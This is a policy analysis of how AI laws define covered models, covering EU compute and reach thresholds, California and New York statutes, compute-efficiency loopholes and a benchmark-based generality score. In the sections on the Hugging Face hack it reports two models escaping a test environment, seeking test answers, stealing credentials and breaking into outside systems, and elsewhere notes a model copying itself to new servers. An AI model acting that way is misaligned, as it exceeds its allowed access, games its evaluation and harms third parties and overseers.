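*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study in the same collection, concerns models that are popular but not especially powerful. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Someone who reads an article that a model wrote does not count, because otherwise every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

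Röttger and colleagues base their argument on bias in chatbots. A chatbot that leans towards one political position, repeats gender stereotypes or gives misleading answers about climate change has a small effect on each user, but across millions of users the effects could add up and shift public opinion. This could happen even if the model is far from the frontier and nobody misuses it. They consider such harm less severe than the catastrophes people fear from frontier models, but much more certain, and they think it is almost certainly happening already.

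They compared several measures and rejected public signs of popularity, such as downloads and internet searches, because these do not show how many people use a model in a given month. Surveys fail because users often don't know which model or version they are using. The remaining option is for the companies that make models available to report each month, for each model, how many registered users, unregistered internet addresses and users of its programming interface sent more than some small number of requests. The AI Office would add up the figures across companies.

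Röttger and colleagues leave the cutoffs open because nobody yet has the data to set them. They expect that companies would have to report once they had some thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, and that a model's reach would become relevant to its risk only at millions of users. They suggest collecting reports for several months before choosing exact figures. This makes sense for any new threshold, since a regulator can then see which models a cutoff would catch. The user totals would still be imperfect, because someone who uses a model through two companies would be counted twice, and one API customer may be running an app for thousands of people.

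Röttger and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide whether reach should count. Counting it would extend the rules to companies with weaker models and require the AI Office to have expertise in bias as well as dangerous capabilities. Reach is a poor guide to the dangers in the previous section, since company insiders who kept their strongest model for themselves and used it to seize power would have almost no users to report. Whether the Act covers such a model is debatable, because its duties centre on models that a provider places on the EU market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the Act.

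### The rules in late 2026

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (8 July 2026) amended other parts of the Act, but the European Commission's online version of *Article 51*, which incorporates those amendments, has the same figure. Article 51 also requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on systemic-risk criteria. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April experts and EU governments were urging an update, but the Commission had not committed to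 one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order safeguards, take a model off the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to designate models a year before the power to fine, but it does not appear to have announced any designation under Annex XIII. The scientific panel, whose alerts could lead to a designation, held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

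Staffing is a constraint, as the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers arrived (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

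### What a presumption does better than a fixed rule

Under a fixed rule at 10^25 FLOP, a company that used that much compute to train a mediocre model would have the same duties as one with a frontier model, and a company that stopped just below the threshold would have none. The Act's presumption allows for correction in both cases. The first company can present its model's poor benchmark results and ask for release from the duties. The second avoids the automatic duties, but the Commission can still designate its model, which reduces the incentive to stay just under the threshold.

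A presumption also makes the developer produce the evidence, since it already knows its model's architecture, training and test results, which the Commission would otherwise have to obtain. Companies that are plainly at the frontier have little to gain from contesting the presumption, so in principle the Commission only needs to decide doubtful cases. Composite thresholds could also serve as presumptions. Nobody can yet show that an average score of 50 is the right cutoff and 45 the wrong one, but a mistaken cutoff does less harm if it only determines who has to produce the evidence.

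The compute threshold can miss highly capable models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Unless someone intervenes, models above the threshold have the systemic-risk duties and models below it do not. Article 51 classifies a model with high-impact capabilities as having systemic risk regardless of its training compute, but under the current guidelines a provider must notify the Commission only if its model meets the compute threshold or is a large enough modification of a model already classified. A frontier-level model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore legally have systemic risk, but nobody would have to tell the Commission, and a small evaluation unit would have to identify it.

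Raising the threshold to 10^26, as has been proposed, would spare the AI Office many notifications about unremarkable models. It would also shift the burden of proof to the Commission for models between 10^25 and 10^26, since the Commission would have to build a case against each one that worried it. Raising the threshold makes sense if most of those models are harmless and the AI Office can identify the rest, but the number of models above the threshold cannot show whether either is true.

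### Enforcing a definition that moves

The Act does not specify how close a model must come to the most advanced models to "match" them. Read strictly, the definition might cover only one or two models. Erben and colleagues would set the threshold to cover 10 to 20. The European Commission has made clear that it regards the standard as relative, and it compares a contested model with the others that exist at the time of notification. A model of a given ability could therefore be classified as having systemic risk if its provider notified the Commission in 2025 but not in 2027.

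That is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rules, because a model does not become safer when a more capable one appears. The small open model that copied itself to new servers in a third of Air and colleagues' trials was well behind the frontier. Erben and colleagues answer that society adapts and that newer models may help defend against the risks of older ones. This is plausible for some dangers, such as software flaws that defenders can find and fix, but it needs evidence for each danger, which a ranking of models does not provide.

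The Commission can still enforce a moving standard if it converts the standard into a number that is fixed for a set period. It could publish a new compute threshold every six months and judge each model by the threshold in force when its provider notified the Commission. The AI Office is well placed to do this because every notification must include the model's compute to two significant figures. If the largest reported run were 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold at one-tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Companies could plan around a published figure, which they cannot do with the phrase "most advanced".

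To change the threshold, the Commission has to adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. With twice-yearly reviews, one change could take effect just as the next review began. Unless lawmakers wrote the formula into the Act itself, the threshold would always be based on a frontier that was several months old.

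## US state laws: the 10^26 line and the powerful models below it

The EU's compute threshold creates a presumption that a provider can contest, and the Commission can also designate models below it. The US state laws use a fixed line instead. In California, a general model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier model", and one trained with less is not, however capable it is. The figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high thresholds in US bills to Biden's order.

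California's first attempt at a law did have a second route, for models that performed as well with less compute.

### The benchmark clause in SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have made developers of "covered models" test for hazardous abilities, certify their compliance each year and report safety incidents to a new state office. An early text, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024, judged on benchmarks commonly used to measure the general performance of leading models. The bill as introduced went further and covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability.

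This was a composite threshold, though it named no benchmarks and gave no weights or formula. The provision about missing one benchmark made it work more like an average than a rule requiring a pass on every benchmark, and would also have stopped a company from escaping the threshold by holding down a single score.

The comparison was awkward to apply because in early 2024 no developer had publicly reported a training run above 10^26 FLOP. A company would have had to estimate how well such a model would score and compare its own model with that estimate. Fixing the comparison to 2024 had a larger effect. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026. The clause would have worked like a compute threshold that fell automatically, reaching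 smaller and smaller developers.

The performance test was removed from the bill over the summer. By the time the California State Assembly's privacy committee analysed the bill, a covered model had to exceed 10^26 FLOP and also cost more than $100 million in compute at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned model (an existing model that has been trained further) counted if it started from a covered model and used at least 3 × 10^25 additional FLOP. A later text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, adjusted the dollar amounts for inflation and let a state agency reset the compute thresholds from 2027. Startups and open-source developers had complained that the bill's uncertain scope could cover them as training became cheaper. Wiener responded by adding a minimum dollar cost, which is the most likely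 reason the performance test was dropped.

A dollar floor gives developers certainty, but as computing gets cheaper, it stops covering models as capable as those it once covered. An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed needs about 56 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that costs about $112 million, which is above the floor. At $1.50, it costs $84 million, and the same model is no longer covered.

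Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which a California State Assembly committee later quoted, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. The discarded clause would have met part of this objection, because it covered smaller models if they were generally capable, but not specialised ones.

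### Definitions in California, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) by the developer. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

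All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of each assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

The phrase "designed for generality" narrows the law. SB 53 would not apply to a model that only designs proteins, even if it was trained with 10^27 FLOP. Biden's order had treated such models more strictly, with a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The phrase also concerns the developer's intention and sets no minimum level of ability, whereas the EU's definition depends on whether a model can competently perform many tasks. The phrase hardly matters for the chatbots and agents that worry legislators,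 because nearly every model trained at this scale is built to be general. Whether the law covers a model therefore depends almost entirely on training compute.

The revenue test reserves the heavier duties for developers judged able to afford the paperwork. A new lab with billions in investment but no sales could therefore train the most capable model in the world and have only the lighter duties.

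In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which defined frontier models differently. A model qualified if it used more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. A model made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, also qualified if the larger one was a frontier model and the smaller one cost more than $5 million to make. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that moved the act towards California's design, with its $500 million revenue test. The act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

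Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also puts its main duties on large frontier developers and adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as rules about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Other bills base coverage on spending alone. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

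| Rule | Which models | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early 2024 | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar general performance on benchmarks | Any |
| SB 1047, summer 2024 | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in compute, or a large fine-tune of such a model | Any |
| SB 53, as enacted | Designed for generality and over 10^26 FLOP | Any, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| RAISE, as first passed | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Those that had spent over $100 million on compute for such models |

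According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53's backers raised its revenue test late in the process from $100 million to $500 million to meet opposition. They also excluded models below the compute line and removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer. Before these changes, a company big enough to be covered could owe duties for its smaller models as well. Afterwards, duties depended on whether the individual model crossed the line, and moving the line required a new statute. The California Department of Technology only advises on the definitions, and the public can comment on all three through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* form.

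In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledged the gap, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### Four kinds of threshold

Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice after his veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they published in June 2025 while SB 53 was still before the legislature, sorts thresholds into four kinds. A developer threshold depends on the company, for instance its number of employees. A cost threshold depends on what went into the model, and training compute is the usual example. A model threshold depends on the finished model's properties, such as its results in tests for dangerous abilities. An impact threshold depends on what happens after release, such as how many commercial users the model has.

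The report is skeptical of general developer thresholds because a company's size is a poor guide to what it has built. It considers compute the most attractive of the cost measures but advises combining it with others for most purposes. Besides the weaknesses described in the first section, one number cannot serve every legislative aim, because laws meant to require incident reports, require safety testing or protect small firms each need to pick out a different set of companies. The report finds tests of risk and evidence of real-world impact promising for safety rules, though harder to put into practice. It also urges legislators to provide ways of replacing the metric when it stops working, as well as updating the number.

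Compute is appealing largely because it is the only measure of a model itself available before the model exists. Test results require a model to test, and usage is known only after release.

SB 53 partly follows this advice. It combines a cost measure with a developer measure, revenue, but includes no model or impact measure.

### The Hugging Face hack and the November review

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills with the usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. According to a California State Assembly committee, the models escaped their test environment through an unknown flaw in the software that connected it to the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then obtained credentials and took over outside computers to get into Hugging Face's live systems.

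California's SB 53 did not require a report of the hack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state considered the hack below the law's reporting threshold, and that Wiener thought Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information.

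In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to work on AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting review came out on 18 November, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The review also calls for wider incident reporting. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

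The review reportedly found that the 10^26 line had left incidents like the Hugging Face hack out of scope, but the line is probably only part of the reason. SB 53's list of critical safety incidents consists mostly of events that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this. Nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face, so a lower compute line would probably not have made the hack reportable. Developers also keep their compute figures secret, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's two models were above the line. California would have to change its definitions of both a covered model and an incident to be sure that the next such case is reported.

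### Most of a leading developer's models fall below the line

Better evidence about the 10^26 line came on 4 December, when Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. Some of the models below the line had advanced the frontier of AI capability. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected progress to speed up as AI took over more algorithm research, even if training runs did not grow much.

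The figure includes the reinforcement learning and other training that follow the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. SB 53 counts those stages too, so the low totals are not the result of leaving something out.

McCandlish did not name the models. Vladimir Nesov, an outsider guessing in the same thread, thought the claim fitted with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the line and several of its Opus models being below it. If at least one Claude model is above the line, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, and because its revenue is far above $500 million, it must have a safety framework. The statute applies that framework only to the company's frontier models, so it would not cover most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic can still test and report on those models voluntarily.

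The disclosure may be a bigger problem for international agreements than for California. Several proposals for slowing AI development rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and backslashN worried that unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, which nobody outside the companies knows.

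### How a capable model stays under a compute line

Better algorithms are the simplest way for a powerful model to fall below the 10^26 line. Nesov gives a rough example in which training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and techniques that became available in 2026 make compute three times as effective. A new model of the same ability would then need about 10^26 FLOP, and one more modest improvement would take it below the line.

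A model's design can save as much computation. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which only some of the parameters are active for any given token. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token applies only to the active ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active at a time, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With every parameter active, the same training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

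Neither technique is an attempt at evasion. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of how governments could regulate AI after training, lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos had identified for reaching frontier ability below a threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding a trained model into a larger one
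- using much more computing power when the model runs

A company that does all the training itself cannot stay below the line by fine-tuning or expanding an existing model, because SB 53 adds later training to the original total. If it uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to improve it, it has exceeded the line. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, enough compute to cross the line. If one company uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train an open model and a second uses 5 × 10^25 to improve it, the result has had 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP of training, yet neither company is a frontier developer. SB 1047's rule for fine-tuned models would not have applied here either, because it was limited to models that were already covered before fine-tuning.

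When a model is distilled from a larger one, the larger model's compute does not count toward its total, as under the EU guidelines. SB 53 does not mention distillation, so a small model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP falls well under the line even if it learned from the answers of a model trained with 3 × 10^26. New York's first definition is the only one in the table that addressed distillation directly, and its minimum dollar threshold was low enough to have a practical effect.

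Reused components raise a similar question. A developer might attach an existing image-reading system to a new language model. Training the image-reading system could have used a great deal of compute, and it is unclear whether a statute that counts changes to "a preceding foundation model" would include that compute.

A model can become more capable without extra training if it uses more computing when it runs. It can reason for longer, work as a group of agents that check one another, or try a problem many times, which raises its success rate as extra tries did in the replication examples. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 when the model can use more computing at run time. None of the thresholds Ansari compares counts this computing. The amount used depends on the customer as well as the developer,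 so the same model can be below a danger level when one company uses it and above it when another does.

### 10^25 or 10^26

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described 10^26 as a starting point. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposed federal rules for models above 10^25 FLOP, but only for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. The accompanying framework (Anthropic, 2026) describes this scope as an attempt to capture models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with the numbers based on the company's current understanding of what training requires.

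David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, criticized the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that this is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP behind leading models. He said the rules would therefore reach developers of much weaker systems, and large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones. Many people suspect that Anthropic benefits from regulation. In a statement quoted by Hashim and colleagues, signatories as different as Steven Pinker and Nate Soares accuse the company of self-serving lobbying.

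Sacks is right that a compute line of 10^25 alone would cover many unremarkable models, and that fixed costs weigh more on small firms. His objection is weaker against Anthropic's proposal, which would exempt a startup that earns $50 million and spends $200 million on research, whatever its compute. The main risk to small firms is that legislators might adopt the lower figure and drop the company test. The hundredfold gap also looks doubtful, given what McCandlish disclosed four days later. If several of Anthropic's leading models took less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than ten times the compute of the 10^25 line.

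McCandlish also argued that the lower line might burden Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it while competitors keep their compute figures secret. A 10^26 line can exempt an efficient developer while covering a wasteful one with an equally capable model, which is a fair argument for lowering the line, whoever makes it.

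Lowering the 10^26 FLOP line helps only for a limited time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a tenfold cut in the line, to 10^25, offsets about two years of progress. An ability that takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to reach today would take less than 10^25 in about 18 months. Leading developers will probably use the savings to train better models and so stay above the lower line for longer than that, but developers a little behind them will be able to reach today's abilities while staying below it.

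### Whether to use compute at all

Some critics would abandon compute thresholds. According to Ansari, Hooker argues that training compute has no stable or consistent relationship with risk, since risk may not rise with compute, and that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training. Watson would replace compute thresholds with a weighted framework covering several sources of capability, in effect a composite threshold. Others, including Pistillo and colleagues, would keep compute thresholds and add capability tests and monitoring after release. Ansari agrees with this second group. McCandlish essentially does too, and wants regulators to consider the size of a training run, what models can do, and how fast AI is accelerating research.

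Those who would drop compute thresholds do not yet have a finished replacement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a federal proposal that OpenAI had published in June for detailing obligations and the overriding of state laws while leaving measurement methods and threshold definitions largely for policymakers to build. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, had the same gap. It listed tests of a company's scale, among them a $10 billion valuation, 500 AI employees and training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and added a capability requirement. The California Legislative Analyst's Office explains that a new seven-member commission would define the capability level. The commission could revise its definition, but a company could not tell from the measure itself whether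 it was covered.

Until there is an agreed measure of capability, a compute threshold can still serve as an early warning and a first filter, as long as nobody treats low training compute as proof of safety. McCandlish's disclosure doesn't undermine this use, because a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP by a competent developer is still likely to be among the strongest.

Compute may be better at picking out companies than models. A developer that has once trained above the line has the staff, data and money to build other dangerous models more cheaply. A law could therefore cover any developer that has done one such run, and apply its duties to every model from that developer that performs about as well as the large one. California's SB 53 had something like this until late amendments tied the duties to individual models. Adding a performance comparison would revive the idea of SB 1047's discarded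 clause in a form that is easier to apply, since the developer would compare against a real model it owns and can test. The rule would cover distilled and efficient models from the leading companies without affecting any small firm.

A compute line of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models. By the usual formula, the 27-billion-parameter open model that copied itself to new servers in a third of Air and colleagues' trials would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 620 trillion to reach 10^26. DeepSeek used fewer than 15 trillion for a much larger model. Any line low enough to include the 27-billion-parameter model would also include many harmless ones, so a regulator worried about such a model has to measure its capabilities.

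## A European proposal to score generality across four cognitive domains

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing a model's abilities directly, instead of starting from training compute, to decide whether it is general-purpose under the EU AI Act. The report, one of the six studies for the Joint Research Centre, covers only the Act's lower tier of documentation duties, not systemic risk.

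The proposal aims for a test that follows the legal text, gives a clear yes or no, is hard to manipulate and will stay useful for about two years. It also applies several rules for combining scores to 15 real models, which shows how much the choice of rule matters in practice.

### Four abilities out of fourteen

The list of domains goes back to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human intelligence in psychology. It places a general factor at the top, ten broad abilities below it and more than 70 narrow ones below those. Earlier researchers had drawn on it for a list of 14 abilities relevant to AI, from memory and vision to navigation and self-control. Burden and colleagues keep four:

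- attention and search, which means finding the relevant information in a larger stream
- comprehension and expression, which covers understanding and producing language
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, or generalising from examples and instructions
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The proposal limits the list to four domains partly to spare developers work and partly because a model can be general without some of the other abilities. For example, a chatbot that cannot control a body can still do many tasks. The proposal presents the four as a minimum and notes that a different selection may be defensible.

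The four domains are better suited to deciding which models must be documented than to triggering safety measures. The ten abilities left out include planning and understanding other people's minds, which matter a great deal for the coup and replication scenarios. A model could score well on all four domains and still be unable to carry out a long plan. Anyone who used this test to detect danger would have to choose the domains again.

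### How ADeLe measures a level

Burden and colleagues reject averaging a model's accuracy across benchmarks, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess is right. They use ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced a few months earlier in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025).

ADeLe starts by labelling questions on 18 scales, each with a written rubric running from 0 (the question needs none of this ability) to 5+ (it needs a very high level). On most of the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. One question can require a lot of one ability and none of another. For example, a well-known psychology puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble she left in a basket, after Anne moved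 it while she was away. The puzzle may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks in this way. Five of the researchers checked a sample of 900 labels, with three people checking each label, and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

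The evaluator then runs a model on the questions and works out its success rate at each level of each ability. A question counts towards an ability only if it makes no higher demand on any other. For knowledge of natural sciences, this rule leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 questions. Finally, the evaluator fits a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − a)))

Here p(x) is the chance of success at level x, k sets how steeply the curve falls, and a is the model's ability score, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues formally define the score as the area under the curve, which is nearly the same number. A model with a score of 4 gets about half of the level-4 questions right, and does better on easier questions and worse on harder ones.

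Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 on natural sciences and answered 62% of those questions correctly. Repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its score would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change. This makes level scores better suited to a legal threshold than average accuracy, because the meaning of an accuracy cutoff changes with the mix of questions. A model's score also stays the same when other models join the comparison.

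To test whether the levels are meaningful, Zhou and colleagues used them to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. For GPT-4o, the predictor ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong 88% of the time, where chance would be 50%. (Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% "accuracy", which seems to be the same figure.) Prediction was weaker on benchmarks the predictor had never seen, especially for models trained to reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 85% to 71%.

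### Tying levels to the share of people who succeed

Burden and colleagues want each level to correspond to the share of people who can solve a question, so that one person in 10^l can solve a question at level l. Zhou and colleagues had used a looser rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1). One person in 10,000 can therefore solve a level 4 question under the first rule, and one in 1,000 under the second.

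The lower levels are fairly easy to check. Researchers could recruit people online, give them a few hundred questions and collect dozens of answers to each. This doesn't work at the top of the scale. If one person in 100,000 can solve a level-5 question, a test of 100,000 people still has a 37% chance of producing no correct answer. A 95% chance of at least one correct answer would take about 300,000 people for a single level-5 question, and about 30,000 for a level-4 question.

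Burden and colleagues suggest measuring questions of medium difficulty and extrapolating, or using language models to pick out the hardest questions and giving only those to experts. Researchers could also recruit people who are likely to succeed. That would show that somebody can solve a question, but not what share of the population can. A human-normed cutoff near level 4 would rest mostly on extrapolation.

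Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried the extrapolation with published results from school tests and reasoning tests. They asked language models to estimate how the whole world's population would do on each question, given who had taken the test and how well they did. They checked the method by having the models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as younger participants. On a public reasoning test called ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for the subgroup's unadjusted results. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true results was 0.5 to 0.7, worse than the correlation of about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results.

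The estimates also cast doubt on averaging the domains. If the scales worked as planned, each extra level would divide the share of people who succeed by ten. Romero and colleagues estimate that an extra level divides it by about 17 for attention and about 5 for knowledge, and barely changes it for comprehension. Attention and comprehension are both among the four domains, and a plain average treats a point on one as equal to a point on the other. The exact figures are unreliable because they depend on the same extrapolation that did badly on TIMSS, but nobody has yet shown that the points are equivalent.

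### Three kinds of mean on 15 models

For their trial, Burden and colleagues used ADeLe's original levels, without human norming. The nine highest-scoring models were:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
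| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 |

The other six models averaged 2.63 or less. The three means differ by at most 0.14 for any model, because most models performed about equally well across the domains.

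The choice of cutoff affected the results far more than the choice of mean. Burden and colleagues tried 17 cutoffs, from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and switching between means did not change any model's classification at any of them. Raising the cutoff from 3.5 to 4.0 cut the number of general-purpose models from eight to four, and only o1 qualified at 4.5. The paper concludes that the arithmetic mean is a reasonable choice because it is the simplest and gives nearly the same results as the others.

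### What counting changed

Counting rules were more sensitive. When models had to reach the bar in every domain, only evenly capable ones qualified, and their number fell quickly as the bar rose. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring at least three of the four domains instead, because even the best models are occasionally weak in one. They found that a small change in the number of domains required could reclassify several models at once.

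For example, whether GPT-4o meets a bar of 4.0 depends on how many domains must reach it. Its scores average 3.90, and their arithmetic mean is 0.06 higher than their harmonic mean. When scores are fairly close together, this gap is roughly their variance divided by their average, which implies that GPT-4o's scores typically sit about half a level from 3.90. At least one must then be above 4.0 and at least one below, so GPT-4o qualifies if one domain is enough and fails if all of them are required.

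The trial did not quite test the rule that Burden and colleagues suggest, because it counted six scores rather than four. Comprehension and expression have separate scales, as do logical and quantitative reasoning, so language and reasoning accounted for four of the six scores. A regulator who wanted to apply a three-out-of-four rule would first have to decide how to combine each pair.

### The cutoff of 4.0

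Burden and colleagues describe 4.0 as an intermediate cutoff that fits regulators' expectations of competence. They say it seems to capture the models that users or experts would intuitively call general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their table and falls below the cutoff on all three means, while the distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters passes on all three.

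This may be a simple slip, since GPT-4o does pass at 3.75, the next cutoff down. Lowering the cutoff would fix the example, but any cutoff low enough to include GPT-4o also includes the 14-billion-parameter model. No cutoff on this average would therefore work for a regulator who thinks the first is general-purpose and the second is not.

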